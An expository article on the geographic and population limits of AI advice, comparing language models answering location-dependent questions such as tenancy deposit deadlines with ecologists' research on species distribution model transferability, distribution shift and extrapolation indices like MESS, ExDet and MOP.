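# How AI advice systems should signal the geographic and contextual limits of their validity

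## What it means for advice to be valid in a place

Much practical advice is correct in some places and wrong in others, because laws, public services, climates and customs differ. For example, the deadline for returning a tenant's deposit depends on where the tenant rents. In California, a landlord has 21 days after the tenant moves out to return the full deposit, or the remainder with an itemized list of deductions, according to California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*. In New York City, the landlord has 14 days after the tenant moves out, according to the New York City Rent Guidelines Board. In London, the limit is 10 days, but under the British government's rules on *Tenancy deposit protection*, the count starts only when the landlord and tenant have agreed how much the tenant will get back.

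Asking how long a landlord has to return a deposit does not quite make sense in Sydney, because a state agency, NSW Fair Trading, holds the deposit (called a bond in Australia), according to the NSW Government's *Residential rental bonds*. Departing tenants claim the money online, and the landlord then has up to 14 days to accept the claim, according to the NSW Government's *Getting your bond back at the end of a tenancy*. An answer of "14 days" would look right in both New York and Sydney but would describe a different rule in each.

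In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) put the deposit question to commercial language models using tenants' Reddit posts, after removing the words that obviously revealed where the writer lived. The remaining sentence or two about an expired lease and a missing deposit would read naturally in any English-speaking city. A question's locale is the place whose laws, services, climate or customs determine the right answer, and the question's wording may not reveal it.

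### Place and population

Two people in the same city may also need different answers. A Californian landlord can generally keep part of a deposit to cover unpaid rent, but if the tenant gives written notice of leaving because of violence in the last 180 days, the landlord cannot use the deposit to cover the period after the tenancy ended, according to California Courts. If a Sydney tenant paid the bond with a state loan called Rentstart and has not finished repaying it, the outstanding part goes back to the state, according to the NSW Government. A London tenant who sues because the landlord never protected the deposit faces a court fee of £387, though tenants on low incomes can apply for a reduction, according to *Tenancy deposit protection*. In New York, the answer depends on the type of tenancy and the date, because comparable protections reached tenants in rent-stabilized apartments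 only on November 15, 2025, according to the New York City Rent Guidelines Board.

Whether advice is valid depends on who receives it as well as where they live. An adviser can state the law of New South Wales correctly for most tenants and still mislead one with a Rentstart loan. The consequences can be more serious outside housing. A visa can bar its holder from a benefit that a neighbour with citizenship may claim, and a common painkiller at its usual dose can be dangerous for someone who is elderly or has kidney disease.

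### How the two kinds of model work

Ecologists have long seen predictions hold in one region and fail in another, mostly with species distribution models, which are statistical models that predict where a species lives from conditions such as temperature and rainfall. In *Species Distribution Modeling for Machine Learning Practitioners*, Beery, Cole and colleagues (2021) break the method into three parts: records of where the species is present or absent, a way of describing each location by its environmental measurements, and a function that converts those measurements to a score between 0 and 1. The modeller fits the function so that scores are high where the species is present and low where it is absent, then computes the score for every location with known conditions and draws the results as a map. The score usually expresses how suitable the habitat is, and Beery and colleagues warn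 against reading it as the probability that the species is there.

*A Test of Species Distribution Model Transferability Across Environmental and Geographic Space* used data from 286,551 forest plots in the western United States. It counted a tree species as present in a plot if surveyors had found it there at any time between 1950 and 2000, and as absent otherwise. It fitted 11 algorithms to each of 108 species, using only climate variables as predictors, such as the maximum temperature of the warmest month and the precipitation of the driest quarter. Few ecologists have absences recorded on that scale. Many have only sightings and must generate comparison points themselves. *Spatial Patterns and Diversity of the Genus Agave*, for example, compared 1,770 records of one plant in southern Iberia with 10,000 randomly placed background points.

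Two properties of habitat suitability models matter when people use them in new places. First, the models find correlations, and almost any predictor with a spatial pattern will correlate with a species' range. *Toward reliable habitat suitability and accessibility models* notes that modellers have demonstrated this by using paintings as predictors. Second, most of the models don't use location itself, so two sites with the same measurements get the same score even if they are on different continents.

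Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters to improve the predictions. This stage is called pre-training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says the material comes from public information on the internet, information from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 also lists synthetic data generated by other models. Developers then train the model further on feedback about its answers, a stage OpenAI describes as aligning the model to human values and preferences. Many products can also search the web while they answer, so a local government's page may directly shape the reply.

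None of these stages requires anyone to record where a statement holds. Text about Californian deposits and text about Sydney bonds go into the same training, and the model can learn which place a statement applies to only from the surrounding words. Feedback may not fix this, since a rater in Ohio has little reason to notice that "21 days" is wrong for Sydney. Two tenants in different places who type the same words also give the model the same input, unless the product supplies their location separately.

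No one has established that what ecologists have learned about species distribution models also holds for language models, so the comparison needs testing. An ecologist has a short list of predictors and the coordinates of every training site, and can calculate how far a new site lies from them. A language model takes free text as input, and its developers disclose its training data only in outline. It can also do things that no species distribution model can, such as look up a rule or ask the user where they live.

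### Covariate shift and concept shift

A new place can differ from the training data in two ways. Let *x* be the input and *y* the right answer. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes, but the relation between input and right answer, *p(y | x)*, stays the same. Under concept shift, *p(y | x)* changes, so the same input can have a different right answer. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) illustrates concept shift with newspapers, where the same article counts as local or world news depending on where the newspaper is.

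Suppose, as an example of covariate shift in ecology, that a tree becomes more common as temperature rises to an optimum, and then becomes rarer. A model fitted only to data from the cool half of the tree's range captures only the rising side of the curve. In a hot region, it predicts that the tree will keep becoming more common with heat when it actually becomes rarer, even though the tree responds to heat the same way everywhere. A similar case in advice is which of two debts to pay off first to minimize interest. Without penalties or fees, the answer is the debt with the higher rate in both Lagos and Lyon, but people in the two cities will describe different kinds of loan in different words.

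The questions people ask AI systems vary by region and by user group. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) took messages from WildChat, a collection of a million queries to OpenAI's models, and sorted them by region and, separately, by how early and how heavily people had used the service. On a similarity scale where random samples of the messages scored 0.96 against each other, messages from different user groups scored 0.61 and messages from different regions scored 0.05. They then tuned three small open models on messages from one region and tested them on messages from another. These models lost 88% of comparisons with copies of the same models tuned on messages from the test region.

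That figure is how often a third model, GPT-4o, preferred the other answer, so it is not an error rate, and the messages include stories and coding requests as well as requests for advice. Part of the gap may come from language, since the Paris message that the paper prints as an example is in French, although the data was supposed to be limited to English. Similarity alone did not predict the loss rate, which was almost as high, at about 87%, for the much milder shift from one user group to another. The groups are based on usage, so they don't measure differences in age or income. Large commercial systems learn from much more varied text, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes language models as fairly resilient to mild covariate shift but subject to abrupt drops in performance when the shift is severe, as with a change of language.

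The deposit question is a clear case of concept shift. Ecologists study a close counterpart, which they call non-stationarity, and the Grasshopper Sparrow provides an example. Doser, Kéry and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for the use of spatially-varying coefficients in species distribution models*, analysed 50 years of bird counts along 2,542 survey routes in the United States. An increase in cropland was associated with fewer sparrows along most of the southern edge of their range, but generally with more in the Northeast and Midwest. Compared with using a single nationwide effect each for cropland and grassland, letting those effects vary from site to site improved the model's score by 775 points on a standard measure of fit that penalises complexity. Letting them vary only with temperature improved the score by 39 points.

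The two shifts call for different remedies. For covariate shift, developers can weight each training example by *p(x)/q(x)*, where *q(x)* is the frequency of that input in the training data and *p(x)* its frequency in the new place, as described in Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*. Inputs that are more common in the new place than in the training data then count for more. The method fails where *q(x)* is zero, because no weight can make up for conditions that the training data never include. For an abrupt concept shift, developers can often do little better than collect new correct answers and retrain. Such a shift can also be impossible to detect from the inputs alone. In the textbook's example, if all cats became "dogs" and all dogs "cats" overnight, the photographs would look the same. Similarly, tenants in Sydney and Los Angeles may ask a question in identical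 words but need different answers.

But whether a difference counts as concept shift depends on what the input includes. Doser and colleagues suggest, speculatively by their own account, that new cropland in the Northeast tends to replace forest, which the sparrow avoids. On the Great Plains, they had expected cropland to replace the grassland where the sparrow lives. A model that included what the cropland replaced as a predictor might need only one relation for the whole country. The deposit question likewise has several right answers when no place is given, and far fewer once "in Sydney" is added. Naming the place turns a problem of concept shift into one of coverage, meaning how much good text about Sydney the model learned from.

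### Measuring performance in a new place

A model interpolates when it predicts for conditions that lie among those in its training data, and extrapolates when it predicts for conditions, or combinations of conditions, that the data lack. Geographic distance does not determine which it is doing, because a valley a thousand kilometres away may have a familiar climate while a nearby summit may not. A site can also have a temperature and a rainfall that are each common in the training data but never occur together there. Extrapolation in advice probably usually involves such new combinations. In a deposit question from a small jurisdiction, for example, only the pairing of a common problem with a place that few people write about is unfamiliar.

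Ecologists commonly report a model's performance as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen site where the species is present than to a randomly chosen site where it is absent. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. A substantial portion of the tree models scored below 0.5 when applied to another region, which means they ranked sites there worse than chance would. There is no agreed pass mark, but *Modelling the potential geographic distribution of triatomines infected by Triatoma virus*, a study of blood-sucking bugs, sets it at 0.80.

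AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that gave every occupied site 0.02 and every empty site 0.01 would have a perfect AUC, but its scores would be useless as statements of confidence because they aren't calibrated. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. For example, about 90% of the answers a well-calibrated language model gives with 90% confidence are correct.

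A model can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated in one place. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with 90% confidence. Of these, 900 come from a country where it is right 95% of the time, and 100 come from a country where it is right 45% of the time. It gets 855 right in the first country and 45 in the second, 900 in all, so it is perfectly calibrated on average. But people in the second country get wrong answers more often than right ones, and the model still states 90% confidence in each.

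### Three ways to fail the tenant in Sydney

Suppose first that the tenant says where they live, but the model has learned the local law badly. Curran and colleagues found this kind of error when they asked what happens in Sydney if a defendant flees before trial. One model cited a section of a New South Wales statute that actually covers offenders with a revoked parole or correction order.

A tenant who doesn't name a place runs a different risk. The model may answer "21 days", which is correct for California, when the tenant lives in Australia. A model's assumed location is the place it answers for when the user names none. If the model assumes California, better knowledge of Australian law won't help the Australian tenant.

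The answer may also leave out which place it is for. "Your landlord has 21 days" is correct for a tenant in Los Angeles and wrong for one in Sydney, but neither tenant can tell whether it applies to them. "In California, your landlord has 21 days" gives the same rule and lets the Sydney tenant discard it. Such a scope statement, a sentence or phrase that says which place or people an answer holds for, is easy to add, but it does not make the rule true. Putting "In New South Wales" in front of an invented deadline probably makes the error more convincing.

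Tests can miss these differences. A test that names the city in every question, as Curran and colleagues' does, measures how well a model answers questions about local law, but it cannot show whether the model would answer for the wrong city when a question doesn't name one.

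## Transferability: how distribution models perform in new regions

Transferability is how well a model built in one place, time or population predicts in another. To measure it, ecologists need records of the species from a place whose data were not used to build the model. Invasive species provide many such places. When people have carried a plant or animal to another continent, researchers can fit a model to its native range, predict its introduced range, and compare the prediction with where it actually lives.

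Early tests gave mixed results. *A Test of Species Distribution Model Transferability Across Environmental and Geographic Space* describes one in which Duncan and colleagues used the native ranges of five South African dung beetle species to predict where they live in Australia. The method worked well for only two of the five.

### Tests on invasive species

*Species distribution models have limited spatial transferability for invasive species* (Liu, Wolter and colleagues, 2020) pools 65 studies of 235 invasive species. The original researchers had scored their models in different ways, so Liu and colleagues converted every score to a scale from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). An AUC of 0.8 becomes 8 on this scale, and random guessing scores 5. They found that models fitted to native ranges averaged 9.39 when predicting those same ranges and 6.64, a score they rate as poor, when predicting introduced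 ranges. Scores for introduced ranges showed no particular improvement over the 14 years of research covered.

Scores varied widely around these averages, both by species group and by destination. Models of birds and mammals scored 7.33 in new regions, while models of aquatic species scored 4.79, slightly worse than guessing, though only nine studies covered them. Models scored 7.87 for species that had arrived in Australia, but 4.87 for species that had arrived in Europe from Asia.

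How well a single model transfers can depend just as much on the destination. *Global Potential Distribution and Climatic Niche Dynamics of the Invasive Alien Weed* fitted a model to the North American range of *Solanum rostratum* and scored its predictions in four other regions with the Boyce index, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when a species' records concentrate in the places that the model rates as most suitable. The model scored 0.82 in Russia and Eastern Europe, 0.62 in Western Europe, 0.17 in China and 0.06 in Australia, so no single transferability score would describe it. The Australian figure rests on only 31 records of a young, localized population and may mean little. In China, however, the weed is widely established, and the paper concludes that it lives there in conditions that would not be expected from its native range.

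A synthesis also depends on the methods of the studies it pools, and many ecologists work with biased records because people record plants in the places they visit, such as near roads and towns. If a modeller compares those records with random points on the map, a model that has learned only where people look will appear to predict where the plant grows. If people in the new country also look near roads, the model will appear to predict the plant's distribution there too.

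Nguyen and Leung (2022), in *How well do species distribution models predict occurrences in exotic ranges?*, reduced this problem by taking their comparison points from places where someone had recorded another species of the same class. They fitted two kinds of model to the native ranges of 647 land species, 591 of them plants, and used them to predict 1,867 invaded ranges. The average AUC was about 0.82 in the native ranges and 0.70 in the invaded ones. Just over half of the predictions for invaded ranges scored below 0.7, the level that Nguyen and Leung treat as useful, and just under a quarter scored above 0.8.

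Those averages would be 8.2 and 7.0 on the ten-point scale, so the drop is less than half as steep as in the 2020 synthesis, mostly because Nguyen and Leung's models scored lower at home. Nguyen and Leung suspect that shared recording habits inflated the synthesis's scores abroad, and that its models transferred even less well than their average of 6.64 suggests. Birds and mammals were the easiest to predict in the synthesis, but Nguyen and Leung's models did worse for them than for plants. Nguyen and Leung had only 26 invaded ranges for mammals and 49 for birds, so neither ranking seems settled.

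Whether a score counts as failure depends on what the prediction is for. *Global Patterns of Niche Changes in Alien Mammals* reports a median AUC of 0.66 for native-range models of mammals tested abroad. That is below Nguyen and Leung's threshold, yet the paper describes the models as transferring well. The median model identified 98% of the places where the mammals live, but it also marked 37% of the comparison places as suitable. A border agency that mainly fears missing an invader might accept that result, but one that can search only a few sites probably would not. Sequeira, Bouchet and colleagues, in *Transferring Biodiversity Models for Conservation*, counted at least 17 measures used in tests of transfer, which makes results hard to compare.

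### Splitting a native range

Invasive species are a selective sample, because failed introductions leave no new range to predict. *A Test of Species Distribution Model Transferability Across Environmental and Geographic Space* avoided this problem by dividing the native ranges of 108 western American tree species. For each species, it split the map into four quadrants at the median latitude and longitude of the occupied plots. It then fitted each algorithm in one quadrant and used it to predict the diagonally opposite one, fitting in the northeast and predicting the southwest, for example.

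Inside the training quadrant, every algorithm had an average AUC above 0.7. In the opposite quadrant, the median was still near 0.7 for most algorithms, so the typical model remained informative. But many of the common algorithms did worse than chance about 30% of the time. According to the study, a conservation manager facing those odds might do better to circle areas on a paper map using their own knowledge of the landscape.

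Almost all the algorithms also tended to over-predict. For species with narrow ranges, they often predicted that the tree would be present in most plots in the new quadrant. Over-prediction alone cannot push AUC below 0.5, because AUC depends only on how the scores rank the sites. But AUC can fall below 0.5 if a model trained only on the cool half of a tree's range ranks sites that are too hot above those where the tree grows.

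The paper describes its test as stringent. Each model was trained on one quadrant of a species' range, and the paper suggests that training on three quadrants and testing on the fourth might have given better results. The models also used the software's default settings and only climate variables, as many conservation users' models do. Specialists often adjust the settings and add predictors such as soil and elevation.

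### Species with a known niche

It is hard to say why a model of a real species fails, because nobody knows all the conditions in which the species can live. Qiao, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *An evaluation of transferability of ecological niche models*, therefore invented 16 species. They condensed 19 climate variables across Eurasia into three axes and defined each species' niche as a sphere in that space, so a species could live wherever the local climate fell inside its sphere. The invented species had no competitors, met no barriers and never adapted, so the relation between climate and presence was the same everywhere. This ruled out concept shift, so any loss of accuracy in a new region had to come from covariate shift and incomplete data.

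The team divided Eurasia into six regions, each with an equal share of the species' suitable area. They fitted 11 algorithms to one region at a time and tested them on the other five. Some test sites had conditions like those in the training region. At others, the value on each environmental axis was within the training range, but the combination was new. The rest had conditions outside the training range. The team scored the models with the true skill statistic, which is the share of occupied sites a model identifies correctly plus the share of empty sites it identifies correctly, minus 1. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.

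All 11 algorithms did well under familiar conditions, but their scores fell as conditions became less familiar. Outside the training range, six scored close to zero, while the other five still did better than guessing. So models can fail in a new region even if the species behaves exactly the same way there.

In a second experiment, the team fitted models to every combination of one to five regions. Scores rose for every algorithm as the number of training regions grew. Part of that gain comes from the design, because the team scored these models on all of Eurasia, and a model trained on five regions had only one new region left to predict. Still, the result supports collecting data from a wider range of places.

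### Why models fail

**Truncated response curves.** A response curve shows how a model's prediction changes with one condition, such as temperature. Suppose a species lives between 5°C and 25°C and does best at 15°C, but a model is trained only on the cool half of that range. Qiao and colleagues describe three strategies for predicting above 15°C. Under truncation, the model treats everything above 15°C as unsuitable, so it misses the warm half of the species' range. Under clamping, it uses its prediction for 15°C at all higher temperatures, so it rates a desert at 40°C as highly as the species' optimum. Under true extrapolation, it continues the upward trend from the cool half, so predicted suitability keeps rising above 15°C.

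Each strategy errs in a different way in this example. In the experiment, Maxent, a popular algorithm that clamps some way beyond the training data, correctly predicted the largest share of occupied sites under new conditions but also produced the most false positives. Algorithms that truncate produced few false positives but missed most of the occupied sites. Better tuning cannot fully solve this, because data from one region can be compatible with infinitely many niches. Qiao and colleagues recommend algorithms that predict broadly when the data are likely to cover little of the niche and narrowly when coverage is likely to be good, but modellers rarely know how much of the niche is missing.

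**Changed niches.** A species may adapt to its new home, or its founders may come from a population with unusual tolerances. The relationship between climate and where the species can live then differs in the new region, which is concept shift. *Biological invasions reveal how niche change affects the transferability of species distribution models* (Liu, Wolter and colleagues, 2022), a second synthesis, pooled 50 studies of 217 invasive species. The original researchers had concluded that the niche stayed the same in 115 cases and shifted in 114, and the evidence conflicted in 37 more. After adjusting for the amount of data and the year of introduction, the team found that a niche shift lowered transferability by 0.54 on a standardized scale (80% credible interval 0.21 to 0.87).

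These counts depend on how researchers define a shift. They have used at least 22 techniques and 13 criteria, and one study of the common reed reached opposite conclusions with two different techniques. The team therefore also looked at the degree of change, using only climates that occur in both ranges. Models transferred better when a species occupied similar conditions at home and abroad, scoring about 1.3 points higher on the ten-point scale with complete overlap than with none. This result is partly circular, since a model fitted to the native range will almost inevitably do badly if the species lives in other conditions abroad. But it shows that models can fail even in climates that the training region also has. In the mammal study, AUC was also lower for species that had expanded into conditions they did not occupy at home.

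**Missing competitors and barriers.** A model can treat a biological limit as a climatic one. Suppose a competitor keeps a plant out of wet valleys in its native range. The model's data show only that the plant is absent where it is wet, so the model will rate wet valleys as unsuitable even in a country without the competitor, where the plant may fill them. None of the 50 studies in the 2022 synthesis had information about such interactions, so it could not estimate how much failure they cause. Islands provide indirect evidence. Nguyen and Leung's models did substantially worse there, perhaps because island communities differ so much from those on the mainland, where most of the species came from.

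Barriers may have kept a recently introduced species from reaching every place where it could live. If a model marks the unreached places as suitable, the test counts those correct predictions as errors, and Liu and colleagues warn against blaming the model in such cases. However, the 2020 synthesis found that recent invasions were easier to predict than older ones, and Nguyen and Leung found the same for one of their two kinds of model. If incomplete spread were the main problem, older invasions should be easier to predict. Nguyen and Leung suggest that species settle in the best sites first and spread to poorer ones later.

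**Shifted correlations between predictors.** Within a region, higher places are usually colder, so a model can use elevation in place of temperature without losing accuracy. The same elevation is warmer closer to the equator, so the substitution fails there. *A Test of Species Distribution Model Transferability Across Environmental and Geographic Space* cites a study of North American and Australian mammals in which Maxent models transferred badly between regions with dissimilar environments, where the correlations between predictors had also changed. Removing correlated predictors in advance may not be enough. When the tree study cut its 19 climate variables to nine that were not strongly correlated, most algorithms performed about the same and one performed worse.

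The substitute can also stand in for something that nobody measured. Nguyen and Leung point out that climate variables may predict where a species lives only because they correlate with an unknown cause, and this correlation may not hold in another country. Checking the predictors alone would not reveal that the correlation had changed.

A model with many predictors can fit chance patterns in its training region that don't hold elsewhere. In the 2020 synthesis, models with more predictors transferred less well, and models with more records transferred better. The case for using fewer predictors is uncertain, however, because the 2022 synthesis found that models with more predictors transferred better. That result may be an artefact, since most models in the 2022 synthesis used either eight or nine predictors, and almost all of those with nine were models of birds and mammals, the group that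 transferred best in the 2020 synthesis.

Modellers can also limit a model's complexity without dropping predictors. *Assessing the Transferability of Species Distribution Models*, a study of three invasive plants, doubled Maxent's default complexity penalty to avoid overfitting.

The evidence that the number of records matters is somewhat stronger. In the 2022 synthesis, the number of native records affected transferability about as much as a niche shift did, and more than any measure of how far the niche had changed. Nguyen and Leung found no benefit from more records, and found a slight disadvantage for one kind of model that they could not explain. They may have missed a benefit because they excluded ranges with fewer than 20 records, or because additional records from one kind of place add little information about others.

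### Whether similar conditions help

If unfamiliar conditions cause models to fail, models should transfer better between similar climates. They did for both the virtual species and the western trees. Both AUC and the share of correct predictions fell as the climate of the test plots moved further from that of the training quadrant. Geographic distance significantly reduced only AUC. The tree study's more than 15,000 such comparisons were enough to detect even a shallow decline, so a statistically significant effect is not necessarily a large one.

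Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in marine species. In *Factors Influencing Species Distribution Model Performance in Tropical Reef Fishes*, they built models for 1,941 species from predictors such as ocean depth, salinity and temperature. They divided each species' records into four geographic blocks, trained the models on three and tested them on the fourth. Models did better on all three measures of performance when conditions in the test block resembled those in the training blocks. For two of the measures, including AUC, no other factor contributed more than this similarity.

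The average AUC in that study was 0.92, far above what the 2020 synthesis would suggest for aquatic species. But the reef-fish models predicted a missing block within the area where a species already lives, while the models in the synthesis predicted an introduced range. The new result is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would perform in another ocean.

The two large studies of invasive species found no clear benefit from similar conditions. The 2020 synthesis included 229 models restricted to climates found in both the native and invaded ranges and 212 that were not. But it recorded similarity only as a yes or a no, so a transfer with a few unfamiliar sites counted the same as one where most sites were unfamiliar. Nguyen and Leung measured similarity more finely, but it varied little in their data. Species that establish themselves abroad usually do so in places that suit them,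 and on average only 12% to 13% of the sites in the invaded ranges had conditions outside those of the native range.

So these null results are weak evidence against an effect that the controlled experiment shows clearly. However, Nguyen and Leung also found that their models did worse the further the invaded range was from the native one, even though most of the climates were similar. They infer that something they had not measured, such as the human population or the other species present, also changes with distance. An index of how unfamiliar a site's measured conditions are would miss such a change.

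### What local accuracy says about transfer

A modeller with no records from the new region may have only a local test score to go by, which is somewhat informative. In the 2020 synthesis, each additional point on the local test was associated with about a third of a point more in the new region (0.34, with a 95% credible interval from 0.05 to 0.63). However, when Liu and colleagues analysed the four groups of organisms separately, only plants showed a clear relation between the two scores.

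Nguyen and Leung also found that models with a higher native AUC tended to do better abroad, but the effect was small. For one of their two kinds of model, raising native AUC by one standard deviation improved performance abroad by about a quarter as much as predicting to an island reduced it. Together, the factors they examined, including native AUC, continent, distance and type of species, explained 24% of the variation in performance for one kind of model and 18% for the other. Someone who knew all of these factors would still often guess wrong about whether a particular model would transfer.

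Local scores can also favour the wrong model. In Nguyen and Leung's study, Maxent slightly outperformed the other kind of model in native ranges but did slightly worse in invaded ones. In the tree study, the random forest algorithm ranked much higher inside the training quadrant than in the opposite one. According to the study, this is a sign of overfitting, which means the algorithm had adapted too closely to local details.

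Local accuracy is only weakly related to transferability, partly because a local test cannot measure many of the factors that affect performance in a new region. In the 2020 synthesis, transferability varied with the type of organism, where it came from and when it arrived, but none of these was associated with local accuracy. Modellers also often test on sites close to their training sites, which inflates the local score. Sequeira and colleagues still sensibly advise against transferring a model that performs badly where it was built, but their review also notes that a better local fit has not always led to better transfer. On this evidence, a language model's high score on questions about one country would be a poor substitute for testing it on questions about another.

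### Newer methods

Deep learning might improve transfer by finding patterns that older algorithms miss. *Harnessing the power of machine and deep learning* (2026) considers this possibility for joint species distribution models, which model several species together. It argues that transfer depends on whether a model can predict beyond the conditions in its training data and stay consistent when interactions between species change. More flexible methods may help with both, but flexibility, which the random forests in the tree study also had, does not by itself supply the missing observations.

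*Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026) used satellite data to predict the number of species of ectomycorrhizal fungi, which live in partnership with tree roots. A self-supervised model derived features from the satellite data without data on how many fungi each site contained. A predictor trained on these features with European samples failed on Asian ones, and vice versa. European sites have many more species, so the European predictor gave far too high a number for Asia.

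The older sets of features failed in the same way. The researchers attribute the problem to what they were trying to predict. The number of fungal species depends on which host trees grow in a region and on barriers that have kept species apart, so similar conditions can support different numbers of species on the two continents. They advise using their combined model only within the range of conditions and regions it was fitted to, and collecting local samples before extending it. In this study, a richer description of each place did not remove the need for local data, though a model of a single species might do better than one that predicts the number of species at a site.

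A country that wants to know which ants might invade next has no local records of those ants to test a model against. *Forecasting alien species establishment and source regions* first tested models of foreign ants already established in Japan against Japanese records, and examined how accuracy varied with the input data and the models' training scores. It then used the results to set criteria for judging models of ants that had not yet arrived. This is better than relying on each model's training score, because the criteria come from actual performance in Japan. The method still assumes that the ants yet to arrive will resemble those already established.

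## Extrapolation: measuring how unfamiliar a new site is

A modeller with no records of a species from a new region usually still knows the region's climate, and can compare it with the climate at the training sites before trusting a prediction. Ecologists have several indices that compare the predictor values at a new site with those at the training sites and measure how unusual the new site is. The indices define "unusual" differently, so two of them can disagree about the same site.

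An invented example shows the differences. Suppose a model of a plant uses two predictors, annual mean temperature and annual rainfall. Temperatures at its training sites range from 5 to 20 °C, with a mean of 12.5 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C. Rainfall ranges from 400 to 1,600 mm, with a mean of 1,000 mm and a standard deviation of 300 mm. The warm sites are mostly dry and the cool sites mostly wet, so temperature and rainfall have a correlation of −0.9.

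### The most unusual predictor

The multivariate environmental similarity surface, or MESS, is probably the most widely used of these indices. *The art of modelling range-shifting species* (Elith, Kearney and Phillips, 2010) introduced it while modelling the cane toad, which has been spreading across Australia.

MESS scores each predictor separately. Let *x* be the predictor's value at the new site, min and max its lowest and highest values at the training sites, and *f* the percentage of training sites with a lower value than *x*.

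| Value at the new site | Score for that predictor |
|---|---|
| Below every training value | 100 × (*x* − min) / (max − min) |
| In the lower half of the training values | 2*f* |
| In the upper half of the training values | 2 × (100 − *f*) |
| Above every training value | 100 × (max − *x*) / (max − min) |

A predictor scores 100 at the training median, falls to 0 at the edge of the training range and goes negative beyond it. A site's MESS score is the lowest of its predictors' scores. In the example, a site at 26 °C scores 100 × (20 − 26) / 15 = −40 on temperature because it exceeds the training maximum by 40% of the training range. Its MESS score is also −40 unless its rainfall scores even lower.

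The software that Elith and colleagues released also maps which predictor produced the lowest score at each site. A modeller can then look for more data on that predictor or consider leaving it out.

The toad study shows why a modeller would want such a map. For the current climate, four algorithms that compared toad records with background points gave similar predictions, with correlations above 0.9 between every pair. When Elith and colleagues applied their models to a much hotter future climate, the predictions diverged widely. The models' scores on held-out records from the current climate barely predicted which of them would agree with an independent model built from the toad's physiology. MESS maps showed that every prediction involved some extrapolation. It was most extreme when models predicted the future climate or used only recorded absences, which covered a small part of the continent.

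### New combinations of familiar values

A second site has a temperature of 18.5 °C and 1,450 mm of rain, both within the training ranges. If 94% of the training sites are cooler and 95% are drier, the two predictors score 12 and 10, so the site's MESS score is 10 and it passes. But no training site is both this warm and this wet. A third site has the same temperature and only 550 mm of rain, which is a common combination. If 5% of the training sites are drier, it also gets a MESS score of 10.

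Elith and colleagues warned that MESS would miss changes in the correlations between predictors and recommended testing for them separately. *Predicting to new environments* (2012) also drew attention to new combinations of values within each predictor's sampled range. Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, then developed ExDet (short for extrapolation detection), a tool that detects both these new combinations and values outside the sampled range.

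ExDet first checks each predictor separately. For each one outside its training range, it divides the distance outside the range by the range's width and makes the result negative, then adds up these values. A site at 26 °C with familiar rainfall scores −0.40. If it also has 1,900 mm of rain, which is 300 mm above a range 1,200 mm wide, it scores −0.40 − 0.25 = −0.65. Its MESS score would still be −40, because MESS keeps only the worst value, as explained in the manual for *r.exdet*, a mapping tool in GRASS GIS.

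If no predictor is out of range, ExDet uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a site lies from the centre of the training data while allowing for correlations between predictors. Let *x* be the list of the site's predictor values, *m* the list of training means and *C* the covariance matrix, which records how much each predictor varies and how the predictors vary together. The squared distance is

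*D*² = (*x* − *m*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*x* − *m*).

With two predictors, this simplifies to

*D*² = (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²),

where *a* and *b* are the site's distances from the two means in standard deviations and *r* is the correlation. The warm, wet site is 1.5 standard deviations above both means, so with *r* = −0.9 its *D*² is 45. The warm, dry site is 1.5 above one mean and 1.5 below the other, and its *D*² is only 2.4. ExDet divides *D*² by the largest value found at any training site. If that value is 9, the warm, wet site scores 5 and the warm, dry site 0.26. A score above 1 indicates a new combination, a score from 0 to 1 indicates familiar conditions, and a negative score indicates a value outside the range of at least one predictor.

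The documentation of dsmextra, a free software package, applies ExDet to sperm whales off the east coast of the United States. Ships had surveyed 949 stretches of sea, and the aim was to use five predictors to estimate whale numbers in 5,285 grid cells. Of these, 65 had a value outside the surveyed range, 45 had a new combination of values, and the other 97.9% had familiar conditions.

The result depends on which predictors the modeller includes. Adding a predictor can only increase the number of out-of-range cells, but it can reduce the number with new combinations. With only depth, surface temperature and biological productivity, 213 of the whale cells had new combinations, compared with 45 when the other two predictors were included. The out-of-range group grew by only 26 cells, so at least 142 cells changed from unfamiliar to familiar when those two predictors were added. This is probably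 because ExDet divides by the largest distance in the training data, which a single unusual survey site can make very large.

The Mahalanobis distance also works poorly when the training data form separate clusters, because it is measured from the centre of all the data. If half the training sites are on cold summits and half are in warm valleys, a site halfway up the slope has a distance near zero even though no training site resembles it.

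Mobility-oriented parity, or MOP, measures distance to actual training sites instead. It comes from Owens and colleagues (2013), in *Constraints on interpretation of ecological niche models by limited environmental ranges*, who use the term strict extrapolation for predictions outside the range of a single predictor. To compute MOP, a modeller finds the distance in predictor space from the new site to every training site, keeps the nearest share of them (10%, for example) and averages those distances. If *d* is that average and *d*max is the largest such average anywhere on the new map, then

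MOP = 1 − *d* / *d*max.

A score near 1 means the site closely resembles a sizeable group of training sites. Sites under strict extrapolation get 0. *Assessing climate niche similarity between persian fallow deer (Dama mesopotamica) areas* used MOP instead of MESS because MESS considers each predictor separately.

MOP scores a site 0 whether it is slightly or far out of range, so sites at 21 °C and 40 °C both get 0 in the example. The same site can also score differently on two maps, because *d*max comes from the map.

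### The dissimilarity index and the area of applicability

None of these indices accounts for how the model uses its predictors. Even very unusual rainfall at a site hardly matters if rainfall has almost no effect on the model's predictions. *Predicting into unknown space* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) therefore proposes a dissimilarity index that weights each predictor by its importance in the model.

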